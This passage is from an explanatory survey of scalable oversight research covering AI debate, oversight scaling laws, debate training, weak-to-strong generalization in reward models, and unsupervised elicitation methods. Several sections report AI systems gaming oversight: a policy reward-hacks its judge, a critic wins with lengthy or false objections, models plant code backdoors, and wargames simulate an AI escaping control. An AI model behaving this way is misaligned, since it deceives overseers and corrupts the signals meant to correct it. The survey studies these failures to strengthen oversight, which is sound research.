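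| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own when there was a critic. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from the models' general capability. The size of the gain also depends on the instructions, since a simpler prompt reduced the first pairing's gain from 14.0 points to 7.3.

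In every pairing, including the two where debate did not help, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them. Leike and colleagues based their proposal on this advantage, but it was not enough for debate to help. The critic also had to know something the judge did not, and the judge had to be able to use it.

Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions while still approving about as many of the right ones. This is the more useful kind of improvement for a reward, because approving wrong solutions teaches the policy to produce them. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals added nothing. Elasky and colleagues measured the quality of the labels but did not train a policy on them.

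### How success depends on the capability gap

A method that works when the judge is slightly weaker may fail when the judge is much weaker. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with games between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has rating $E_G$ in a game and its opponent has rating $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

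$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

An overseer has a 50% chance of beating an opponent with an equal rating and a 1 in 11 chance of beating one rated 400 points higher. Each model has one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. Engels and colleagues plotted both against the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena. They assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises linearly, then levels off when further intelligence no longer helps.

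How well oversight works as models improve depends on how fast evaluators improve relative to the models trying to mislead them. In debate, judges improved with general capability but debaters did not become more successful at misleading them, which favours oversight. In a game about hiding malicious behaviour in code, the attackers improved faster than the inspectors, mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked rather than because their working backdoors were harder to spot.

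Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen if developers crossed a large capability gap in several steps, as in recursive reward modeling, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so using smaller steps lowers the risk at each one but adds more steps that could fail.

To see the trade-off, suppose both lines rise by one point for each point of general rating, and the final model is 800 points above the first overseer. If an overseer has an advantage of $A$ points against an equally capable opponent, the chance that all $n$ steps succeed is

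$$\left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(800/n - A)/400}}\right)^{n}.$$

| Number of steps | Success if $A = 400$ | Success if $A = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

Splitting the capability gap between overseer and model into four steps more than triples the chance of success when the game favours the overseer. If the game favours neither side, extra steps only add chances to fail. Recursive oversight therefore needs tasks in which the overseer has an advantage over an equally capable opponent.

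Engels and colleagues applied the same calculation to their four games, using the measured lines and the best number of steps for each.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
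| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would score 50% in debate. All the rates fall as the gap widens, though debate's levels off near 50%. The numbers come from simple games in which researchers asked the models to behave deceptively, and they depend on the assumption that the steps are independent. Recchia and colleagues add that the debate questions did not get harder as the judges improved, so stronger judges may have known more of the answers without being better at evaluating arguments. Engels and colleagues did not train a policy on the overseers' verdicts, so the overseers' opponents could not learn a particular overseer's weaknesses.

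### Training against an assisted judge

Training a policy against a judge is a harder test of the judge than measuring its accuracy, because training rewards the policy for finding the judge's errors. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran this test at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. The task was competition mathematics. They checked final answers against a key to measure progress, but did not use the key in training.

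In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favourable votes, with no separate reward model. In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short critique before the judge voted. If the solution earned 0.75, the critic earned 0.25. Training improved the policy in both roles at once.

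The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. In the baseline, the reward then kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less informative about which answers were right. With the critic, the verdicts stayed about as informative for much longer, and the policy kept its accuracy.

| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on test problems |
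|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

At its peak, the critic added only 2 percentage points of accuracy, or about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. In practice, it matters more that accuracy didn't decline later. Developers can't see when accuracy peaks on a task without an answer key, so they need a method that is safe to run past that point.

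The policy learned to exploit an even weaker judge sooner, but adding a rebuttal from the solution's author offset this. Rebuttals had not helped in measurements by Elasky and colleagues, who had warned that their results might not carry over to training.

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training probably leads to exploitation of the judge by default. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, the policy became more accurate but the critic learned to win with false objections.

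The judge in the DeepMind experiment also lacked access to the reasoning that the policy and the critic wrote before they answered. It saw only the finished solution and critique. The reasoning could show a judge how the policy reached its answer, if the judge can follow it. To make solutions more readable, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained a model in 2024 to write solutions that a small verifier could check. Elasky and colleagues point out that this training makes reasoning easier to follow without directly rewarding true conclusions.

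The result covers one kind of problem, with short answers that are either right or wrong, and a judge not much weaker than the policy. The 150-word limit stopped the critic from overwhelming the judge, but it may become a problem on harder tasks because a subtle mistake can take longer to explain.

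## Weak-to-strong generalization in reward models

Assisted evaluation tries to give the reward model better labels, whereas research on weak-to-strong generalization leaves the labels as they are and relies on the model that learns from them. A strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels sometimes judges better than the supervisor. If this worked reliably, the evaluator could be weaker than the policy, because the reward model would correct many of the evaluator's mistakes.

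Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea at OpenAI by having small language models supervise large ones. They hoped this would work because a model that can write complicated code probably also represents internally whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only has to get the model to use that representation, which is called elicitation, rather than teach it to judge code.

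### Teacher, student and ceiling

The experiment compares three models. The weak supervisor, or teacher, is a small pretrained model that the researchers finetune (train further) on correct labels. It then labels a fresh set of examples and gets some of them wrong. The student is a large pretrained model finetuned on the teacher's labels. The strong ceiling is the same large model finetuned on correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

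$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models. In one task, a model judges whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. The teacher, GPT-2, was 64.7% accurate. The student, Qwen-14B, reached 93.4% when trained on correct labels and 77.9% when trained on GPT-2's labels. The PGR is therefore $13.2/28.7$, or 46%. PGR is 0 when a student only matches its teacher and negative when it does worse.

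Burns and colleagues used models built like GPT-4 and trained on the same text, but with amounts of compute that differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. They tested the models on three kinds of task. The first was 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to yes-or-no questions. The second was chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move. The third was reward modeling, using the comparisons OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. In this task, the teacher was a small reward model trained on people's choices, and the student was a larger one trained to predict the teacher's choices.

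In the reward modeling task, the "correct" answer is the one that human labelers preferred. A student that reached the ceiling would match a reward model trained directly on human labels, including any errors those labelers consistently made. The experiment tests whether a large reward model can recover human judgement from a poor copy of it. Burns and colleagues use this as a stand-in for the harder question of whether a reward model could recover the truth from human judgement, which nobody can yet test directly.

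### Poor recovery in reward modeling

In almost every combination of sizes and tasks, the student did better than its teacher. How much better depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR with plain finetuning | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student are close in size | PGR falls |
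| ChatGPT reward modeling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

Reward modeling, the task closest to how developers train assistants, had the lowest recovery. Narrowing the gap between teacher and student did little to raise it. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to models that outperform people, and they left open why reward models did so much worse than the language tasks.

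Part of the loss came from overfitting to the teacher. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on the reward modeling task rose and then fell within a single pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 percentage points to the PGR. But finding that moment requires correct labels, which the developers of a superhuman model would not have.

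### Bootstrapping, confidence and generative finetuning

Burns and colleagues tried several ways to raise the recovery. In bootstrapping, the teacher trains a slightly larger model, which labels data for an even larger one, and so on up to the full-sized student. Bootstrapping with two intermediate models clearly improved the chess results, because chess students learned well from teachers close to their own size. It gave small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modeling, where narrowing the size gap between teacher and student had not helped.

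The confidence loss lets the student disagree with its teacher. Write $f(x)$ for the student's probability that the answer is yes, $f_w(x)$ for the teacher's, and $\hat f(x)$ for the student's answer rounded to 0 or 1. In training, the student's prediction moves towards the target

$$(1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat f(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is usually 0.5. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9. Plain finetuning pulls the student down towards 0.3, so that it learns to answer no. With the confidence loss the target is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.65$, and the student continues to answer yes.

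On the language tasks, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and the largest student. For smaller students it was slightly worse than plain finetuning. The method reinforces the student's predictions whether or not they are right, so it should help only where the student is right more often than the teacher when the two disagree. The results of Lang, Huang and Li show how much this varies. The table gives their PGR in per cent, with Qwen-14B as the student throughout.

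| Dataset | Teacher | Plain finetuning | Confidence loss | Selective labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | GPT-2 | 46.0 | 61.0 | 64.8 |
| | Qwen-1.8B | 44.8 | 59.4 | 70.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | GPT-2 | 3.9 | −10.8 | 14.9 |
| | Qwen-1.8B | 17.6 | 32.9 | 40.7 |
| CosmosQA (reading and common sense) | GPT-2 | 21.4 | 27.5 | 35.2 |
| | Qwen-1.8B | 21.2 | 20.9 | 44.6 |

The confidence loss made the student worse than GPT-2 on BoolQ when GPT-2 was the teacher. With a better teacher, it nearly doubled the performance gap recovered (PGR) on the same dataset.

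The last column shows results for Lang, Huang and Li's proposed method. They train the student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. If the predicted probability is high enough, the student learns from its own answer. Otherwise, it learns from the teacher's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. This method did best in all six rows. However, training the student to make this prediction requires correct answers from other datasets, which plain weak-to-strong training does not have.

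Generative finetuning helped most for reward modeling. Burns and colleagues first trained the student to continue the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including both good and bad answers, without telling it which answers people had preferred. They then trained it on the teacher's labels. The PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though they gave the ceiling model the same preparation. With ideal early stopping as well, it reached 30 to 40%, similar to the other tasks. They think the extra text makes the model represent the relevant concept more strongly, so that it can learn the concept from a few flawed labels. However, some of the conversations contained answers written by people or stronger models, so the student may also have learned from better examples than its teacher could have provided.

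### Why a student can outperform its teacher

A student trained to copy a teacher can outperform it only if it learns the teacher's correct labels more readily than the wrong ones. With unlimited data and a student that can fit anything, training would produce a perfect copy, mistakes included, and the PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues found signs that students do learn the correct labels more readily. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. Students still copied some errors, since they agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right.

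Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out a simple case exactly. Their student is linear, for example a single trainable layer on top of a frozen network, and the measure of error is the mean squared error. One can split the teacher's error $e$ into a part $e_\parallel$ that the student is able to reproduce and a part $e_\perp$ that it is not. Let $A$ be the error the student would still make if it trained on perfect labels. Then

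$$\text{teacher's error} = \|e_\parallel\|^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + \|e_\parallel\|^2.$$

The student outperforms the teacher when $\|e_\perp\|^2 > A$, that is, when the teacher error it filters out exceeds the error its own limits add.

A more accurate teacher can therefore produce a less accurate student. Suppose $A$ is 0.5. The first teacher has an error of 4, all of which its student can reproduce, so the student's error is 4.5. The second teacher has an error of 6, but its student can reproduce only 1 of it, so the student's error is 1.5. Li and Cai show that even knowing exactly how large the teachers' errors are and how they overlap is not enough to predict how well a student will do, because that also depends on the student. Their exact results do not apply to finetuning a whole network, because such finetuning is not linear in the labels.

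In this account, a student benefits when its representation makes the truth easy to express and the teacher's mistakes hard to express. Finetuning on weak labels also seems to improve the representation. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear classifier on a large model's internal activations, and got 72% accuracy on average across several language tasks. Finetuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Finetuning the model on weak labels first, then training the linear classifier on correct ones, gave 78%. The weak labels had made the right concept easier for a linear classifier to extract, even where the model's own answers remained worse.

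Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that weak-to-strong generalization can happen in a simplified reward model. The true reward is a sum of parts, each of which depends on a single direction in the space of inputs. One direction might correspond to whether an answer follows a safety rule and another to whether it is well organised. Pretraining has narrowed each direction down to a small subspace for the student, but the student doesn't yet know the exact direction. A small teacher, specialised in one part of the reward, has learned that part's direction approximately. The student generates inputs that lie mostly in the relevant subspace and trains on the teacher's scores for them.

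The student then finds the direction in a number of steps that depends on the size of the subspace, not the size of the full input space. In the team's simulation, inputs had 1,024 dimensions and the subspace had 128. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the theory predicts about $128^{3/2} \approx 1{,}450$ steps for the student, compared with around 100 million for ordinary training on true scores. After 10,000 steps, the student's neurons for the taught part had an alignment of about 0.95 with the correct direction, where 1 is perfect, and its neurons for the other part were still almost perfectly aligned with their own direction. In the ordinary training run, the neurons for the other part drifted towards the new direction and lost their original alignment.

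The proof supports only limited conclusions about evaluators. The ordinary run drew its inputs from the whole space, so it differed from the weak-to-strong run in inputs as well as labels, and its failure is not evidence that weak labels are better than true ones. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the student's error on the taught direction will be smaller than the teacher's. The student is better because it learns the new part of the reward while keeping other knowledge that the specialised teacher never had. If the teacher were systematically wrong about what makes an answer safe, this mechanism would not correct the error. The analysis also covers only the features, not the final layer that combines them into a reward.

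### Mistakes that teacher and student share

A student can gain the most from a teacher whose mistakes differ from its own. Li and Cai cite 2025 experiments by Goel and colleagues in which the gains from weak-to-strong training depended on how well the teacher and student complemented each other, as well as on the teacher's accuracy.

To see why, take 1,000 comparisons between two answers. The teacher misjudges 300 of them, and the student, left to itself, would misjudge 200.

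| | Mistakes are independent | Teacher shares all the student's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Student's mistakes that the teacher labels correctly | 140 | 0 |
| Comparisons on which the two agree | 620 | 900 |
| Share of those agreed labels that are wrong | 10% | 22% |

The teacher's labels could correct 140 of the student's 200 errors if the two make mistakes independently, but would confirm all 200 if their mistakes overlap completely. Teacher and student also agree far more often when they share errors, so a developer without correct labels could easily mistake the overlap for a good sign.

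Results with model teachers may not carry over to human teachers, mainly because students may repeat human mistakes more readily. Language models learn from human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including where people go wrong. A strong student could then easily learn to fit human labels by predicting the labeler's reaction. The students in the 2023 experiments had never trained on the output of small models, and the larger students seemed to have difficulty imitating the small models' mistakes. Burns and colleagues expect that this may have made their results too favourable. When they varied the kind of error in the labels, students did better with errors that were difficult to imitate.

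They also point out that much of the knowledge they elicited was probably in the pretraining text. GPT-4's pretraining had already included many science questions with good answers written by people before the teacher supplied any labels. Nobody will have written good judgements of work beyond human ability, so a superhuman model would have to learn to judge such work in some other way, and that ability may be harder to elicit. As a first check, the team used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label pictures for a model pretrained only on unlabelled images. The student still did much better than AlexNet. This shows that the answers don't need to be in the pretraining data, but people are good at classifying pictures, and the task is very different from judging a research plan.

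The leak is probably larger in some later experiments. The Llama models in the next study were instruction-tuned, so their developers had already trained them on human preferences. This may be one reason the students in that study often recovered far more than the 10% seen in 2023.

### Testing reward models on unfamiliar preferences

In the original experiments, the teacher's training data, the examples it labelled and the final test all came from the same source, but real evaluators also have to judge outputs unlike those they learned on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained teachers on ordinary photographs and had them label pictures damaged in 19 ways, such as by noise or blur. For 11 of these, the student trained on those labels did worse than its teacher.

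In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested weak-to-strong generalization in reward models, using three datasets of comparisons about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The models came from the Llama and Qwen families, with teachers of 1 to 2 billion parameters and students of 8 billion. In each run, the teacher learned from half of one dataset and labelled the other half for the student. The team then tested the student on new comparisons from the same dataset and, without further training, on the other two datasets of the same kind.

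The table shows the percentage of comparisons judged correctly by each Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences. The ANCHOR row is for a student trained with the team's own method on the same weak labels as the plain student.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Student, plain finetuning | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
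| Student, ANCHOR | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Large model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Large model trained on each dataset's own labels | 79.3 | 72.6 | 77.3 |

The plain student performs acceptably on HelpSteer3 but little better than chance on Anthropic Helpful. A developer who tested it only on HelpSteer3 would have missed this weakness.

Most of this fall would have occurred even with a perfect teacher. The student is 18.2 points behind a large model trained on Anthropic Helpful itself, but a large model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels is also 11.7 points behind, so only about 6.5 points come from the weak teacher. Averaged over all 24 transfers, the plain students were 6.4 points behind, and weak supervision accounted for 1.2 of those points.

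The students also kept most of their lead over their teachers. With plain finetuning, the student beat its teacher in 22 of the 24 transfers to another dataset, though three of those wins were by less than a point. On the dataset it had trained on, it beat the teacher in 9 of 12 cases. Students trained with the confidence loss were less reliable and did worse than their teachers in five transfers. I read these results more as evidence that preferences learned from one source transfer badly in general than as evidence that weak-to-strong gains vanish.

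The datasets also differ in what counts as a good answer. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People chose the preferred answers in both datasets, while UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings. A reward model trained on one dataset may therefore fail on another because it applies a different standard rather than a mistaken one. Le and colleagues say their design can't separate these causes.

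ANCHOR, short for representation anchoring, is a partial remedy based on the idea that finetuning on one dataset overwrites general knowledge that would have been useful on others. During training, a frozen copy of the original model processes the same answers as the student, and a penalty grows with the distance between the two models' last-layer activations. The student can still learn from the teacher's labels, but the penalty keeps it closer to the original model. Training takes about 14% longer. The penalty has to be light, because the strongest version tested stopped the student from learning enough.

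Across all transfers, ANCHOR cut the average shortfall from 6.4 points to 5.5, removing most of the part due to weak labels. It can't do much about the rest. In the worst case, a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 2.6 points below its small teacher on Anthropic Helpful. The large Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels also scored below that teacher, so better labels would not have been enough there.

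The experiments on overoptimization showed that a reward model's accuracy on fixed comparisons is of little use for predicting what happens when a policy is optimized against it. Le and colleagues went slightly beyond accuracy by having their Llama reward models pick the best of four answers. ANCHOR's picks were right 2.2 percentage points more often than the plain student's. Neither they nor Burns and colleagues trained a policy against their reward models, though Burns and colleagues named this as a test for later work. A student that copies a few of its teacher's systematic mistakes could have a high PGR, and a policy trained against it could still learn to exploit those mistakes.

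### A recovery of 1,537.5%

One of the results in the study by Le and colleagues is a PGR of 1,537.5%. It comes from the Qwen models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmlessness, with the confidence loss. The teacher was 87.97% accurate, the ceiling 88.05% and the student 89.20%, so

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{89.20 - 87.97}{88.05 - 87.97} = \frac{1.23}{0.08} = 15.375.$$

The test set had 1,222 comparisons, so the ceiling model got about one more right than the teacher did, and the student got about 15 more right than the teacher. The student's improvement is modest, and the figure is huge only because that improvement is divided by the tiny gap between the teacher and the ceiling model.

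A PGR like this is also unstable, because the ceiling's accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.42 points. If the ceiling had been one standard deviation higher, the PGR would have been about 250%. If it had been one standard deviation lower, it would have fallen below the teacher and the PGR would have been about −360%, even though the student's accuracy was the same. The Llama student on the same dataset gained 5.08 points over its teacher, four times as much as this student, and its PGR was 151%.

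Preference data are prone to this problem. The gap between teacher and ceiling was at most 5.3 points on the six preference datasets, and less than one point in four of the twelve cases, compared with almost 29 points on the science questions described earlier. Human preferences are noisy, which limits how much any model can outperform a small one. Le and colleagues report PGR for comparison with earlier work but rely mainly on plain differences in accuracy.

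### Which labels and which teachers to trust

Even a poor teacher gets some labels right, and a student could learn from those alone if there were a way to identify them. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network, called a trust function, that uses the teacher's internal activations as it finishes its answer to predict whether its label is correct. The network trains on a dataset with known answers and then scores the teacher's labels on other datasets. The student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

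On chess puzzles, a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher found the right move only 6.9% of the time, but about 95% of the labels that passed the filter were correct. A 14-billion-parameter student trained on these filtered labels solved 44.1% of new puzzles, compared with 38.1% after training on unfiltered labels and 39.9% after training on the same number of correct labels. Using each student as the next teacher raised the result to 48.2%. With a different family of models, however, the student trained on filtered labels solved 41.5%, less than the 54.5% solved by the student trained on correct labels.

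The weak teacher's filtered labels worked better than correct ones mostly because of which puzzles they covered. The filter favours easier puzzles, whereas the correct labels were for a random selection. When the team kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the student still solved 43.6%. A chess engine also rated some of the teacher's "wrong" moves as better than the official ones.

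Uzunoğlu and colleagues, who describe their results as nearly lossless, measure recovery from the student's accuracy before training, whereas PGR starts from the teacher's accuracy. On general-knowledge questions, the same small teacher scored 52.6%. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 79.4% before training, 86.0% after training on unfiltered labels, 87.1% with filtered labels and 87.0% with correct labels. Measured from the student's initial accuracy, unfiltered labels recovered 87% of the possible improvement and filtered labels 101%. Measured from the teacher's accuracy, the student would already have recovered 78% before any training. The first measure is stricter here because it doesn't credit the teacher for accuracy the student already had.

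All of these tasks have right answers, and the study did not cover human preferences. A trust function for reward modeling would need training comparisons with known correct judgements. If those judgements came from people, the function would favor the labels that people agree with, and the evaluator's systematic errors would pass the filter. The functions also worked less well when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. On the general-knowledge questions, ready-made reward models filtered labels less well than trust functions in all eight pairings.

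Jeon and colleagues' method, RAVEN, trains a student on a weighted average of several teachers' labels and adjusts the weights during training. The student starts with examples on which all the teachers agree, which gives it some basis for judging them later. In one test, teachers trained on comparisons about helpfulness labelled comparisons about harmlessness. GPT-4o judged the resulting policy's answers, and RAVEN beat the best alternative by 33%. In most cases, RAVEN gave the highest weight to the most accurate teacher without using any correct labels. But if all the teachers share a mistake, the student learns it first and then gives more weight to whichever teacher makes it most consistently.

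Li and Cai prove that no method can choose correctly in every case without some correct labels. They construct two situations in which the inputs, the two teachers, their labels and the students are the same, and only the correct labels differ. A student trained on the first teacher's labels has a lower error than that teacher in one situation and a higher error in the other. The best weighting of the two teachers also differs. Any procedure that uses only the teachers' labels must behave the same way in both situations, so in at least one of them it will be wrong at least half the time about whether the student improves on the teacher.

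In Li and Cai's linear setting, a limited number of correct labels can be enough to choose among teachers. The number needed depends on how many teachers there are and how their students differ, not on how large or complex the student's representation is. This takes far fewer labels than labelling a whole training set, but someone must still be able to correctly judge at least a sample of outputs from the range where the weak evaluator is uncertain.

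## Labels found by internal consistency alone

Unsupervised elicitation does not need the external labels, however poor, that weak-to-strong training still requires. It assumes that a pretrained model already represents which answers are good, so developers can find labels by searching for a set that is internally consistent according to the model. They can then train a reward model on those labels as they would on human labels.

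### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first well-known method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS looks for truth in a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes a text.

For each yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, CCS makes two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No". It records the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the final word itself no longer stands out. A small linear probe turns the activations into two probabilities, $p^+$ that the "Yes" text is true and $p^-$ that the "No" text is true. Training adjusts only the probe, to minimise the average over all questions of

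$$\big(p^+ - (1-p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Swapping $p^+$ and $p^-$ on every question leaves the loss unchanged. CCS therefore sorts the questions into two groups without establishing which group has the answer "yes". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate.

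Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. For one model, adding wrongly answered questions to the prompt lowered the accuracy of its direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower CCS's accuracy. Burns and colleagues took this as early evidence that a probe can find knowledge that a model's answers don't reflect.

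Another method took the direction in which the activations of the two texts differed most, with no consistency condition. It was 70.1% accurate, almost as good as CCS. Truth was apparently so prominent in the activations on these datasets that a method hardly needed the consistency condition to find it.

### Features that satisfy the loss without being true

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss can't single out truth. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, let $h$ be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it does not. A probe that gives $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$ has zero loss, the same as a perfect truth detector, because the two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero.

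The proof shows that such probes can exist but not that training will find them, so the team at Google DeepMind also ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. On these prompts, CCS and two simpler methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. In many runs, CCS instead learned to detect perfectly which word had been added.

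A more realistic version added an opinion from a character called Alice, again chosen at random. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the question, but earlier examples in the prompt showed her misclassifying texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave the answer Alice would have given about companies, while the rest gave the correct one.

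Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes in the second experiment may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, not Alice's beliefs. Their broader argument doesn't depend on which of these the probes detected. A language model predicts text written by many kinds of people, so it probably represents what different political groups, cultures and famous individuals believe. Those beliefs are also mostly consistent, so adding more consistency conditions will not necessarily rule them out.

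*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) is one attempt to fix this. It groups similar activations and normalises each group separately to remove distracting features before the search. This can remove a feature such as the banana, but the most prominent remaining feature still may not be truth.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) proposed Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a search that uses the model's predictions instead of its activations. ICM looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. Burns and Leike co-wrote the 2025 paper with Jiaxin Wen, who had led the 2024 study in which RLHF taught models to mislead human judges.

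Let $D$ be a set of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. Its mutual predictability is

$$P(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big),$$

where $P_\theta$ is the pretrained model's probability for a label after it has read all the other labelled examples. The score is high when the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model recognises.

Labelling every example "true" also follows a single rule, so ICM adds a penalty for contradictions:

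$$I(D) = \sum_i \sum_j c(x_i,y_i,x_j,y_j), \qquad U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D).$$

Here $c$ is 1 if two labels contradict each other and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of predictability against consistency. Two labels contradict each other if they mark different answers to the same sum as correct, or if one ranks answer A above B and the other ranks B above A. Wen and colleagues started with $\alpha = 50$ and lowered it to 20 or 30 if the search was rejecting too many labels.

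### Four statements about honesty and unit tests

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements for the model to label true or false:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

There are 16 ways to label the four statements true or false. Exactly one of the first two statements is true, and exactly one of the last two, which leaves four ways. A model that has learned the concept of harmlessness should treat statements 2 and 4 as consistent with each other, so the labels false, true, false, true should score highest.

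The paper gives no probabilities for this example, so the table uses invented ones. For simplicity, the model gives all four labels in each row the same probability.

| Labels for statements 1–4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | $I$ | $U$ with $\alpha = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | 0 | −21 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | 0 | −71 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.20 | 0 | −322 |
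| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | 4 | −14 |

The second row is as consistent as the first, but it treats "harmless" as if it meant "harmful". The model's understanding of the word counts against this labelling, whereas the CCS loss would have scored both labellings the same. The third row favours both honesty and hacking the tests, which is hard to explain with a single rule.

The last row has the highest score because its labels are so easy to predict, even though the formula counts its two contradictions in both directions. In practice, Wen and colleagues found that maximising $U$ alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

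### How the search works

Even 1,000 examples have $2^{1000}$ possible labellings, so ICM searches step by step. It begins with a few examples, usually eight, and labels them at random. At each step it does the following:

1. It picks an example, which may already have a label, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
2. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries every consistent pair of labels for those two examples and keeps the pair with the highest $U$.
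3. It keeps the change if $U$ has risen. If $U$ has changed by $\Delta \le 0$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.

The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and gradually falls, as in simulated annealing. A change that lowers $U$ by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted at the start, but only about 21% after 1,000 steps. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search move away from a poor set of starting labels. In one test, the search recovered most of its accuracy even when all the starting labels were wrong.

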